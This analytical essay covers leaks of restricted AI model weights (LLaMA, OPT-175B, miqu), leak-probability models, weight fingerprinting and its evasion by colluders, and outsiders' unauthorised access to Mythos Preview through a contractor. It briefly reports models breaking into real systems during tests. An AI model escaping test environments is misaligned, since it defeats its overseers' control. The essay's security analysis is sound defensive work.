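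An expected public release could make a leak more or less likely. Recipients may feel less guilty about leaking a model that everybody will have in two weeks, and the developer has less reason to guard it, but people who want the model can wait. Stability AI had promised to publish both of its models, and both leaked. OpenAI had also planned to publish GPT-2, which did not leak. LLaMA and miqu leaked even though Meta and Mistral had announced no plans to publish them, so a leak does not require a promised release. Such a promise does limit the damage, since the Stable Diffusion leak gave the public the model only about five days early.

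Seven cases are too few to test any explanation properly. The models people wanted most also tended to be easy to run and have looser screening, so these possible causes are hard to separate. Demand fits the cases best, but it also affects whether anyone hears about a leak.

### Leaks that nobody notices

The known leaks were discovered because somebody posted the files where thousands of enthusiasts would see them. Reporters then wrote about the posts and asked the developers for comment. If a recipient had instead given a copy to a friend, sold it to a competitor or lost it to an intruder, reporters would have had no post to write about, and the developer might never have found out.

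Even publicly posted weights can attract little notice. OPT-175B's weights were on one of the most popular sites for AI models, under the model's real name, and the page got only six likes. A private transfer would have been much harder to spot. The absence of a known leak is therefore good evidence that a model did not become popular on public forums, but weak evidence that every copy stayed with its approved recipient.

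The selection also works in the opposite direction, because a leak makes headlines while a restricted release that passes without incident may get no coverage. Many researchers have shared models with a few colleagues under similar terms, and hardly anyone has written about how those arrangements ended. Leaks are probably more common among famous cases than among all restricted releases, so dividing the number of leaks in the table by the number of rows would not give a meaningful leak rate.

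How much the lack of reported leaks matters depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. Hobbyists usually share what they find, so a developer worried about widespread public use will probably hear of a leak quickly, though too late to reverse it. An intelligence service or criminal group that obtained a restricted model would have good reason to keep it secret.

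## How likely is a leak when thousands hold a copy?

Developers lose control of weights once they are downloaded, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so one leak is enough to end a restriction. A developer with an access list therefore needs to know how likely it is that at least one recipient will leak the weights. This risk can grow as more people gain access, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024).

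### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each recipient leaks the model with probability p, and that recipients are independent, so one person's leak makes nobody else more or less likely to leak. Each recipient keeps the model private with probability 1 − p. Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times gives the probability that all n recipients do so, and the chance of at least one leak is what remains:

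1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a small programme of 50 recipients, to the 668 entities that had OPT-175B in July 2022, and to the 4,000 outside researchers who, according to The New York Times (2023), received LLaMA.

| Recipients | Risk if p is 1% | Risk if p is 0.1% | Risk if p is 0.01% | Highest p that keeps the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 975 |
| 668 | 99.9% | 49% | 6.5% | 1 in 13,000 |
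| 4,000 | Almost 100% | 98% | 33% | 1 in 78,000 |

With 4,000 recipients, a leak is almost certain even if only one person in every 1,000 would share the model. The last column comes from solving the formula for p. To keep the chance of a leak among 4,000 recipients to 5%, p can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/4,000), or about 0.0000128.

No application form can distinguish a person with a 1 in 78,000 chance of leaking from one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. A record without leaks would not help much either. If none of n recipients leaks, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of a given recipient leaking is below about 3/n, because at that value there would still be no leaks 5 percent of the time. To show that the chance was below 1 in 78,000, a developer would need about 234,000 recipients and no leaks.

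### How long before the first leak?

The probability that someone leaks a file also depends on how long they have it, since a person who keeps it private for a week may not do so for five years. Let r be the leak rate per recipient per day. With n recipients, the expected wait before the first leak is 1/(nr) days. The chance of a leak within t days is 1 − e^(−nrt), where e is about 2.718, which reaches 63 percent by the end of the expected wait. Since n and t appear only as a product, we can measure exposure in recipient-days. Ten people who have a model for 30 days add up to 300 recipient-days, as do 300 people who have it for one day.

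The LLaMA leak allows a rough estimate of r, the rate of leaks per recipient-day. The figures here are calculated from reported numbers and are not published estimates. If all 4,000 researchers had the weights for the full seven days before the leak, that is one leak in 28,000 recipient-days, or 3.6 per 100,000. Meta approved people case by case, so the real exposure was probably smaller and the rate higher. If only 500 people had the weights by then, for an average of three and a half days, the rate would be 57 per 100,000.

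One leak is very little to base a rate on. Even if the exposure was exactly 28,000 recipient-days, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 13 per 100,000. Below 0.09, a leak that early would have had less than a 2.5 percent chance of happening. Above 13, LLaMA would have had less than a 2.5 percent chance of lasting that long. The expected waits vary just as widely:

| Recipients | At 0.09 per 100,000 | At 3.6 per 100,000 | At 13 per 100,000 |
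|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 years | 18 months | 5 months |
| 668 | 4.5 years | 6 weeks | 11 days |
| 4,000 | 9 months | 1 week | 2 days |

The middle column may be too pessimistic for other models. LLaMA is famous because it leaked quickly, so it is not a typical case. The leak rate also probably falls over time, because the people most eager to leak act early and demand for a new model tends to peak around its launch.

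### Did LLaMA's recipients leak more readily than OPT-175B's?

By 3 March 2023, the 668 entities with OPT-175B had held it for a total of about 147,000 entity-days since 26 July 2022, and nobody had reported a leak. The 3/n rule also applies to exposure, so the upper limit is about 2 leaks per 100,000 entity-days. That is lower than LLaMA's central estimate of 3.6 but well inside the interval around that estimate.

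If recipients of both models leaked at the same rate and exactly one leak occurred, there was a 16 percent chance that the leaked model would be LLaMA, because LLaMA accounted for 28,000 of the combined 175,000 days. The contrast between the two programmes is therefore weak evidence that Meta chose its LLaMA recipients less carefully.

The copy of OPT-175B that later appeared on Hugging Face barely changes this. If it was a leak from the first half of 2023, and Meta approved nobody after July 2022, OPT-175B went between 134,000 and 255,000 entity-days before leaking. If the two models had equal leak rates, a gap at least that large, with LLaMA leaking first, would occur by chance 10 to 17 percent of the time.

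However, these comparisons assume that each entity Meta AI counted was one person, although some may have been whole universities. If four people at each entity could reach the OPT-175B files, but only one person could reach each copy of LLaMA, LLaMA's share of the exposure drops from 16 to under 5 percent, and the difference between the programmes would look real. But LLaMA's recipients may also have shared their copies with colleagues, and if they did so to the same extent, the figure returns to 16 percent. Meta has not published how many people had access to either model's files, so the two cases can't show whether the leak rates differed.

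The n in the formula should be the number of people who can copy the weights, including system administrators who may never use the model. Counting institutions instead can make a list look much safer than it is. At p = 0.1 percent, the formula gives a list of 50 institutions a 5 percent risk. If 200 people at each institution can copy the file, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the risk is 18 percent for a single institution and over 99.9 percent for all 50.

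### Unequal and connected recipients

Real recipients are not all equally likely to leak. Suppose that 3,999 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking, and that one enthusiast who believes all models should be free has a 50 percent chance. The chance of at least one leak is 52 percent. Without the enthusiast, it would be 4 percent.

Better screening can reduce the risk, but only if the reviewers find the enthusiast. If they have a 50 percent chance of doing so, the risk falls to 28 percent. Picking 50 of the 4,000 applicants at random and rejecting the rest would cut it to less than 1 percent, because the enthusiast would have only a 1 in 80 chance of being picked. A shorter list would help somewhat less in practice, because a real developer would not choose at random and the keenest applicants may be first in the queue. Unlike screening, though, shortening the list does not require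 the developer to know who the enthusiast is.

Recipients are not independent either. They read the same forums, may run the same insecure software, and feel the same public demand for a model. For example, a model might have an even chance of becoming popular, with each recipient having a 0.2 percent chance of leaking it if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The average p is still 0.1 percent, but the risk of a leak among 4,000 recipients is 50 percent instead of 98. For 50 recipients, the risk hardly changes. Shared causes like this make at least one leak less likely than under the basic formula, but they make several leaks at once more likely. The lower risk of a leak should give the developer little comfort, because the models people badly want are the ones that most need protection.

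### Grimes's model of large secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used similar mathematics to estimate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that a leak by any one member, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole group. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is:

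1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People involved | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
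| Unsound forensic methods at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the risk that a secret gets out within five years exceeds 5 percent if more than 2,521 people know it. Over ten years, the limit falls to 1,257 people.

Grimes deliberately used high figures for the number of people who knew each secret. For PRISM, for example, he counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer would have known about it. This lowers his estimate of p. He also used only secrets that came out, which raises the estimate, but he thought the first effect was probably larger.

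Grimes's rates would have been a poor guide to LLaMA. For 4,000 people, they imply an average wait of between one and 61 years before a leak, but LLaMA leaked after a week. The central estimate for LLaMA is 13,000 leaks per million recipients per year, 53 times Grimes's highest figure. Even the bottom of LLaMA's interval, about 330, is higher than the rate in any of his three cases.

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which helps explain the gap. A conspiracy is defectible if its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. Someone who exposes a government secret may go to prison, and also incriminates himself if he took part in the wrongdoing. A LLaMA recipient who believed Meta wouldn't trace the copy risked little, and could please thousands of people by posting it under a made-up name. A leaker of weights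 also doesn't have to persuade a journalist that the leak is real, since anyone can run the file to check.

Grimes's paper also contained an error, which nmrqip (2016) pointed out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes had applied a formula for groups of constant size to groups that shrink. His curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as members died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change. Counting recipient-days adds up risk in the same way, so it also works for an access list that grows or shrinks. Deleting a copy reduces only the risk from then on.

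The original formula is also poorly suited to fast leaks. Because φ can't exceed 1, it never gives an average of more than one leak a year, however many people know the secret. For LLaMA's first week, it could not give a risk above 2 percent, even with four million recipients. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, switched from years to weeks, which raises the ceiling to one leak a week. This changes his results for big groups considerably. With 886,640 drug-company employees, the chance of exposure reaches 95 percent after 45 weeks in the weekly version, but after about three years in the yearly version at the same leak rate per person. The expected wait of 1/(nr) has no such ceiling and does not depend on the unit.

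In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that three cases could not establish a general value for p when one estimate was over 50 times higher than the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Robbins's objection is even stronger for restricted models, since LLaMA and OPT-175B provide only two cases. Grimes's main conclusion does not depend on an exact p. He argued that secrets that last probably do so because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

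### Fewer copies, fewer people, less time or better screening?

A copy can escape through one of the people allowed to use it, or through an intruder or a badly configured server. If c is the yearly rate of break-ins and accidents per copy, m is the number of people with access to each copy, and h is the yearly leak rate per person, the total rate for C copies is:

C × (c + m × h)

Suppose 100 institutions each give 20 people access for a year, with one break-in or accident per 1,000 copies a year and one insider leak per 10,000 people a year. These rates are invented, but they show how the four measures compare.

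| Change | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 26% |
| Half as many copies | 0.15 | 14% |
| Half as long | 0.15 | 14% |
| Half as many people per copy | 0.20 | 18% |
| Screening that halves the insider rate | 0.20 | 18% |

Whatever the rates, halving the number of copies lowers the risk at least as much as halving the number of people per copy or the insider rate, because it reduces both kinds of leak. Halving the time that recipients hold copies would work just as well in theory, but a downloaded file doesn't expire, and a developer can't verify that recipients have deleted every backup.

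Limiting how many people can open each copy is comparatively easy and doesn't exclude any institution. Grimes argued that a scientific conspiracy couldn't survive by letting only a few insiders know, because other scientists would check the claims, but that objection doesn't apply to weights. If a university lets five named people open the file, its other employees can't leak it unless they get around the restriction.

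Screening is the hardest of the four to rely on. The US government investigates people before giving them access to classified information, and some still leak it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), agencies referred 120 suspected leaks to the Justice Department in 2017 and 88 in 2018. From 2009 to 2016 they averaged 39 a year, ranging from 18 in 2015 to 55 in 2013. These counts don't account for the number of people with access, so they aren't leak rates, and agencies may have become more willing to report leaks. But screening is unlikely to have changed enough to explain such swings. People's reasons for leaking probably changed more, and investigators can't foresee those in a background check done years earlier.

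RAND, a US research organisation, also advises AI companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access only to individuals who need it, and only for as long as they need it. Companies that keep their weights in-house have a better public record than Meta had with LLaMA's access list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this would not include thefts that were never made public.

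The number of copies is also the factor a developer can change most. To keep the risk of a leak to 5 percent in the 144 days between LLaMA's announcement and Llama 2's release, Meta would have needed each recipient to be about 400 times less likely to leak than the central estimate if there were 4,000 recipients, or about five times less likely if there were 50. Careful selection and a stricter licence might achieve a fivefold reduction, but there is no evidence that they could achieve a 400-fold one.

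## Can a leaked copy be traced to the person who leaked it?

Meta could probably have found out whose access led to the LLaMA leak, but only because the torrent's creator had left a personal download link among the files. The weights seem to have been the same for every recipient. A developer can now mark each copy differently within seconds. The mark can show which recipient's copy leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, and it cannot undo the leak.

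### What the download link could prove

In an interview transcript he published as shawwn, Presser said he would be shocked if Meta did not search its list of links until it found the one in the torrent. Meta could have learned from a match whose link it was, but not who had used it, because Presser and everyone who ran his script in time had used it too.

Meta's download records from before the torrent appeared would have been more useful, because few people could have had the link then. Servers normally log the network address of each computer that downloads a file. A download from the recipient's university would have pointed to the recipient or a colleague, while one from an unrelated network might have suggested that the link was stolen. Meta has not said whether it checked these records.

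If the leaker had deleted the link, Meta would probably have had no evidence of who leaked the weights. Presser's files matched the torrent exactly, but this is weak evidence that all recipients got the same files, because he used the leaker's link. His files would have matched even if Meta had prepared a separate version for each link. Di Ferrante's comparison is better evidence, because he checked the leaked files against Meta's official version. If he got that version through a different link, Meta sent at least two recipients identical weights.

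There is no public record that Meta ever named, sued or otherwise punished the leaker. A few days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action by Meta, and the torrent was still available. The takedown notices that followed targeted websites and people passing copies on. Meta may have withdrawn the recipient's access without outsiders knowing.

### Putting a different mark in each copy

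A fingerprint lets a developer tell copies apart. The developer changes each recipient's weights slightly, records who received which changes, and compares any leaked copy with the record. The changes must not make the model noticeably worse, and they must survive ordinary use.

Seven months after the leak, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria showed how to do this with LLaMA. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, relied on the fact that many arrangements of a model's weights perform the same calculation. Each layer contains thousands of small units whose results the model adds together. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the sum. For the 7B model, the procedure is:

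1. The developer chooses 64 places in the model, two in each of its 32 layers, and prepares 256 possible orderings for each place.
2. It gives every recipient an identifier made of 64 numbers, one for each place, and records it.
3. It rearranges the recipient's copy according to those numbers and sends it.
4. If a copy leaks, the developer applies all 256 orderings to the original at each place and notes which one comes closest to the leaked weights.
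5. It compares the resulting 64 numbers with the identifiers on record.

The match can be partial, because even eight correct numbers out of 64 would occur by chance only about once in 100 million cases.

Marking the 7B model this way took 3.5 seconds on ordinary processors, and a model about the size of LLaMA's largest took 37 seconds. At those speeds, Meta could have marked all four models for 4,000 recipients in about three days on one machine. Computing time would therefore not have been a serious obstacle, although this particular method did not yet exist in February 2023.

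Reordering the weights would have made some research harder. For example, anyone with a reordered copy would have added Vicuna's delta weights to the wrong weights and got a useless model. The deltas worked for so many people, which suggests that Meta had not reordered anyone's copy.

The developer needs the leaked file to read a mark in the weights. If somebody offers the leaked model through a website, the developer may only be able to send it prompts. The developer can then use trained responses, which are unusual answers that the model gives to secret questions.

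Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found a way to add thousands of these secret question-and-answer pairs to a model. To choose an answer, they ranked the model's possible next words by likelihood, skipped the top ones that together made up 80 percent of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. This makes the answer odd enough to recognise but plausible enough that training the model to give it does little damage. They put 24,576 pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant drop in quality, whereas comparable earlier methods had managed a few hundred. Having many pairs is useful because a website's operator can block a secret question after seeing it once.

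A simpler approach is to give each recipient's copy its own secret trigger, as in *EmbTracker* (2026). The developer then tries every recipient's trigger on the suspicious model, which would take at least 4,000 prompts for a list as long as LLaMA's.

### A method that can mark 10,000 copies

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the leaks of LLaMA and miqu among the reasons for developing its method, PPMoE. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now build. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. PPMoE changes which expert the router picks only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

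Each recipient gets a code with 16 positions, and each position holds one of four symbols. That allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different codes. For each of the 64 combinations of position and symbol, Liu's team trained a small set of weight changes that steers the router towards a particular expert. To make a recipient's copy, the developer adds the 16 sets for that recipient's code to the model. Training all 64 sets took 1.3 hours on one A100 for a model with 7 billion parameters. After that, each new copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

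Liu's team made 50 marked copies of each of five models and read every position of each copy's code correctly. They then issued up to 10,000 codes at a time and matched every copy to the right recipient in all ten trials. When they could only send prompts and read the model's text, they recovered the full code in 234 of 240 cases, using 128 prompts per copy. They mistook none of the unmarked originals for marked copies.

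On average, the marked copies kept 96.9 percent of the original models' accuracy on four tests. Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 percent on a reading test, while Qwen3 rose from 63.8 to 67.3 percent on the same test. They tested only three copies of each model, so some of this variation may be chance. A developer would still want to check a marked copy before sending it to a customer that depends on it.

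PPMoE also depends on the developer keeping the unmarked original to itself. If an intruder or employee took that file, it would contain no recipient's mark.

### Do marks survive quantisation and further training?

People who download a leaked model often compress it or train it further, whether or not they know about a mark. At the computer maker Lenovo, Guo, Zhu and colleagues tested another way of marking weights (*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2025). *LineageMark* (2026) describes a method that lets several users mark the same model in turn. The results are broadly similar.

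| Method | After quantisation | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | At least 99.4% of the mark readable at 3 bits, using the slower of two ways to read it | 100% readable, in one model |
| Guo and colleagues | Mark detected every time at 4 bits, except 84% for one small model | Roughly 70 to 80% of marked places readable |
| *LineageMark* | 100% readable at 8 bits, over 90% at 4 bits | 100% readable after five lightweight kinds of training |
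| Liu and colleagues | 100% readable at 4 bits, if the developer has the weights | At least 98% readable |

Secret questions are less durable. Nasery's team put 8,192 of them into a model, and just over 60 percent still worked after further training on the Alpaca data. That would leave about 5,000, which is plenty to identify a copy.

A developer can still use a damaged mark as long as the mark doesn't point to the wrong recipient. Guo's team marked 50 places and counted a user as identified if at least 30 matched. With 100,000 users, the chance that any wrong user would pass was 0.007 percent. For a small model whose marks survived less well, they lowered the requirement to 28 places, and the chance rose to 0.2 percent. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues considered false accusations the most serious error, because a few of them would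 make every accusation doubtful.

These figures come mostly from the methods' own designers, and some of the tests were mild. Liu's team trained their marked models on only about 600 examples, compared with 52,000 for Alpaca. It is also harder to protect a mark from someone trying to remove it than from someone compressing the file. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a person who understood their method could erase the recipient's identity without harming the model. Meta would then know that the model was an unauthorised copy of LLaMA, which nobody doubted in 2023, but not whose copy it was. Guo and colleagues list several older methods that other researchers had since defeated, so a mark that looks secure when a developer distributes a model may be defeated while copies still exist.

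### When recipients compare their copies

*Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, by Boneh and Shaw, describes an unavoidable weakness of marks that differ between recipients. Two recipients can compare their files and find part of the mark wherever the files differ. They can then alter that part to hide who they are.

Suppose one recipient's mark is 0011 and another's is 0101. The marks differ in the two middle positions, so the pair can release a copy marked 0111, which matches neither. If the developer gave 0111 to somebody else, it may accuse an innocent person.

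Codes that resist this kind of collusion use the positions where the colluders' marks happen to agree. The colluders can't distinguish these from the rest of the file, so they presumably leave them alone. The mathematician Gábor Tardos designed the best-known code of this kind, which Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, built from random choices:

1. For each position, the developer picks a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
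2. It gives each recipient a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy leaks, it looks at every position where the copy has a 1. Recipients who also have a 1 there gain √((1 − p)/p) points, and those with a 0 lose √(p/(1 − p)) points.
4. It accuses anyone whose total exceeds a fixed threshold.

If p is 0.1, for example, a recipient with a 1 gains three points and a recipient with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent person has a one in ten chance of gaining three points and a nine in ten chance of losing a third of a point, so their average gain is zero. The colluders' combined score rises over many positions, however they mix their copies, because every 1 in the leaked copy must have come from at least one of them.

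The code has to be long enough for the guilty to stand out. For m recipients, up to k colluders and an error probability of at most ε, *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) gives the maximum length of Tardos's code as:

100k² ln(m/ε)

With 4,000 recipients, ten colluders and a 1 percent chance of error, this is 100 × 10² × ln(4,000/0.01), or about 129,000 bits. Ten times as many recipients would raise it only to about 152,000, but doubling the colluders to 20 would quadruple it to about 516,000. A long access list is therefore not much harder to protect against collusion than a short one, provided the number of colluders stays small.

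The length of Boneh and Shaw's earlier code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the number of colluders makes the code about 16 times longer. Tardos proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than the square of that number, so only the constant factor can be improved. Škorić's team reduced that factor to about a fifth of Tardos's, which would shorten the code in the example to roughly 26,000 bits. Later work has lowered the factor further, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019).

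Language models have much more room for such codes than films, where a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute. LLaMA-7B has about 52,000 weights for each of the 129,000 bits. But current methods use little of that room. The 64 numbers in Fernandez's method amount to 512 bits, and the 16 symbols in PPMoE amount to 32 bits.

PPMoE assigns its codes in Tardos's style, but they are far too short for his guarantee, so the evidence that they resist collusion comes from experiments. Liu's team simulated groups of recipients who averaged their weights. With 10,000 recipients in total, the team always identified every member of groups of up to five. A larger set of symbols and weight changes raised this limit to 20. Averaging is fairly easy to trace, because the result still shows roughly what share of the group had each symbol. Tardos's proof also covers colluders who choose,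 position by position, what to put in the leaked copy.

Nasery's team dealt with collusion by giving each secret question to a random selection of recipients. They simulated 2,048 copies and 2,048 questions, and each copy had a 24.3 percent chance of containing any given question. Three colluders who run their models side by side can refuse to answer whenever the models disagree. But all three copies share about 29 questions, and on those the models agree. An innocent recipient's copy typically contains only seven of those 29, so the colluders stand out. In the simulations, the developer almost always caught at least one of them.

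Another response to pooling is to mark models so that a merged copy no longer works properly. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes this for image models.

### The marked copy of miqu

Mistral's miqu is the only known language model leak in which the developer has said the leaked copy carried a mark. Within days of the files appearing on Hugging Face, Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee, VentureBeat reported.

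The case is consistent with successful tracing but does not prove it. Mensch did not explain whether the mark had led Mistral to the customer, or whether each customer's copy had a different mark. The customer might have admitted the leak, or Mistral might have sent that quantised version to only one company. Mensch identified the leaker as an employee, which a mark in a customer's copy could not have revealed by itself. Somebody at the customer must have confessed or investigated, unless Mistral had given individual employees their own copies.

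Knowing the source of the leak did not get the model back. Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove it. When a user suggested removing it in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others promised to upload it again or share it by torrent. One quoted an anonymous Discord user: "report your ethical considerations to my download folder". Most were probably joking to some extent, but any of them could have followed through. A takedown would have removed only one page, as it did with LLaMA.

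### Would tracing deter a leak?

Boneh and Shaw expected the threat of detection to discourage people from releasing copies. That is plausible for a recipient who could lose a career, a contract or access to future models. It is much less plausible for an intruder, someone who applied under a false name, or a careless professor who doesn't know the files have left the department's server.

In the invented example of 100 institutions with 20 people each, marks that deterred half of the insiders who would otherwise leak would cut the yearly risk of a leak from 26 to 18 percent, as much as the screening did. Deterring all of them would still leave a risk of about 10 percent from break-ins and accidents, but institutions might also guard their copies better if they knew a leak could be traced to them.

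A mark is unlikely to deter every insider when 20 people share a copy. It would identify only the institution, so each of the 20 could reasonably hope to avoid being identified. To trace the leak to one person, the institution would have to record who opens or copies the file. Even then, an accused employee could claim that somebody else had used their account, as the owner of the leaked LLaMA link could have. If the developer can produce any recipient's marked copy within seconds, it would also have to convince a court that it had not made the leaked copy itself.

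For the marks to deter leaks, people also need to know about them, or at least suspect them. *BlackCATT* (2026), which deals with organisations that train a model together, argues that colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught, and that this preserves the deterrent. That uncertainty may put off a cautious person, but it may not stop someone who believes that all models should be free or who has never heard of fingerprints.

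The two known cases offer little evidence about whether traceability deters leaks. Nobody knows whether Mistral's leaker was aware of the mark, or whether LLaMA's leaker noticed the personal link. Neither company has announced any punishment, so later recipients have seen two leaks without visible consequences. If developers never punish leakers, the threat of being traced will probably become a weaker deterrent.

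To trace a leaked copy, investigators also need to examine the file or the model's outputs. They can download the whole file if a hobbyist posts a torrent, and they can at least send prompts to a stolen model if a company sells access to it. They can do neither if an intelligence service runs its copy on a closed network, so a recipient who sells the weights privately runs a much smaller risk of being traced than one who posts them on 4chan.

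When a developer finds a leaked copy, a mark still lets it identify the recipient responsible and stop sending them new models. The developer can also tell whether several copies came from one leak or from several.

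## Does an access list hold better when the developer keeps the weights?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement, so Anthropic's list failed at least as fast as Meta's. But there is no report that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders' access.

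### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave access to about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into a system. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for exploits overnight and found them finished in the morning.

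Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using the model regularly since launch day. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models.

One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used this person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). To find the model, they guessed its web address from the format Anthropic used for other models, with help from data stolen from Mercor, a recruitment and training company for the AI industry. Hackers had got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude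 Mythos*.

Guessing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model, because a server can check whether an account has permission to use that model. The contractor's credentials evidently passed whatever check there was. The contractor's staff may have had permission to test Mythos Preview, or their accounts may have worked for more models than they should have. Public reports don't settle this.

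### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm how or when the group got in.

Those details come from Bloomberg's unnamed source, who supported them with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the longer extract in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that somebody outside the programme could use the model that day. It is weaker evidence of when the access began, and it can't show what the group had done before.

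The source said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reported that they had been "building simple websites", and Tom's Hardware reported that they chose simple tasks to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. People who admit to unauthorised access have an obvious reason to describe it as harmless, though this account may be true. The claim that they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models likewise comes only from the group.

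*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 23 April 2026) reported that the group still had access, but it relied on a Bloomberg report from two days earlier. Anthropic had good reason to close the route once it knew about it, but there is no public account of how or when the access ended, or of what happened to the contractor's employee.

### Was a leak inevitable?

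David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had chosen only about 40 companies, by Fortune's count, but he thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Each addition to the list made the model more likely to reach somebody who shouldn't have it.

Lindner is right to count people instead of companies, but his explanation doesn't fit this incident well. The group got in through someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, apparently on the first day. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, gave a better explanation when he told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Anthropic could have cut the list to five partners and still had the same problem. A developer that wants to know how many people can reach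 its model has to count testers, suppliers and their staff, who may not be on the published list.

Outside evaluators' systems caused Anthropic another kind of problem that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. A configuration error in a third party's evaluation environment had let the models reach the internet.

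Tim Mackey of Black Duck, a software security firm, thought Anthropic's publicity had worked as a challenge to outsiders, much like a hacking contest. That fits the earlier leaks, in which public demand seemed to matter more than how many people were on the access list.

Lindner also said that if a random Discord forum had got access, "it's already been breached by China". The group had a member with a contractor's credentials, so its success doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence service also got in. But such a service would be good at recruiting or hacking a contractor, and wouldn't reveal its access to a reporter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), one unnamed person told Semafor in June that US officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, a later model. Nobody has publicly confirmed that access.

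Anthropic still lengthened the list after the incident. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, for a total of roughly 200. Each had to meet security requirements first, though the announcement doesn't specify them. Such requirements may make partners more careful, but they wouldn't close a route through a contractor unless Anthropic applied them to contractors too.

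Anthropic did not expect to restrict this level of ability for long. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. An access list is easier to defend for a year than permanently, but this one was going to grow, which would make it harder to defend.

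### LLaMA and Mythos Preview compared

| | LLaMA (2023) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the list failed | 6 or 7 days | Less than a day, by the group's account |
| Weak point | Probably an approved recipient, or someone using a recipient's link | A contractor's employee |
| Known outsiders | Thousands, probably | A handful |
| Could the developer end their access? | No | Yes, once it had found them |
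| Could the developer log their use? | No, only downloads from its own server | Yes |
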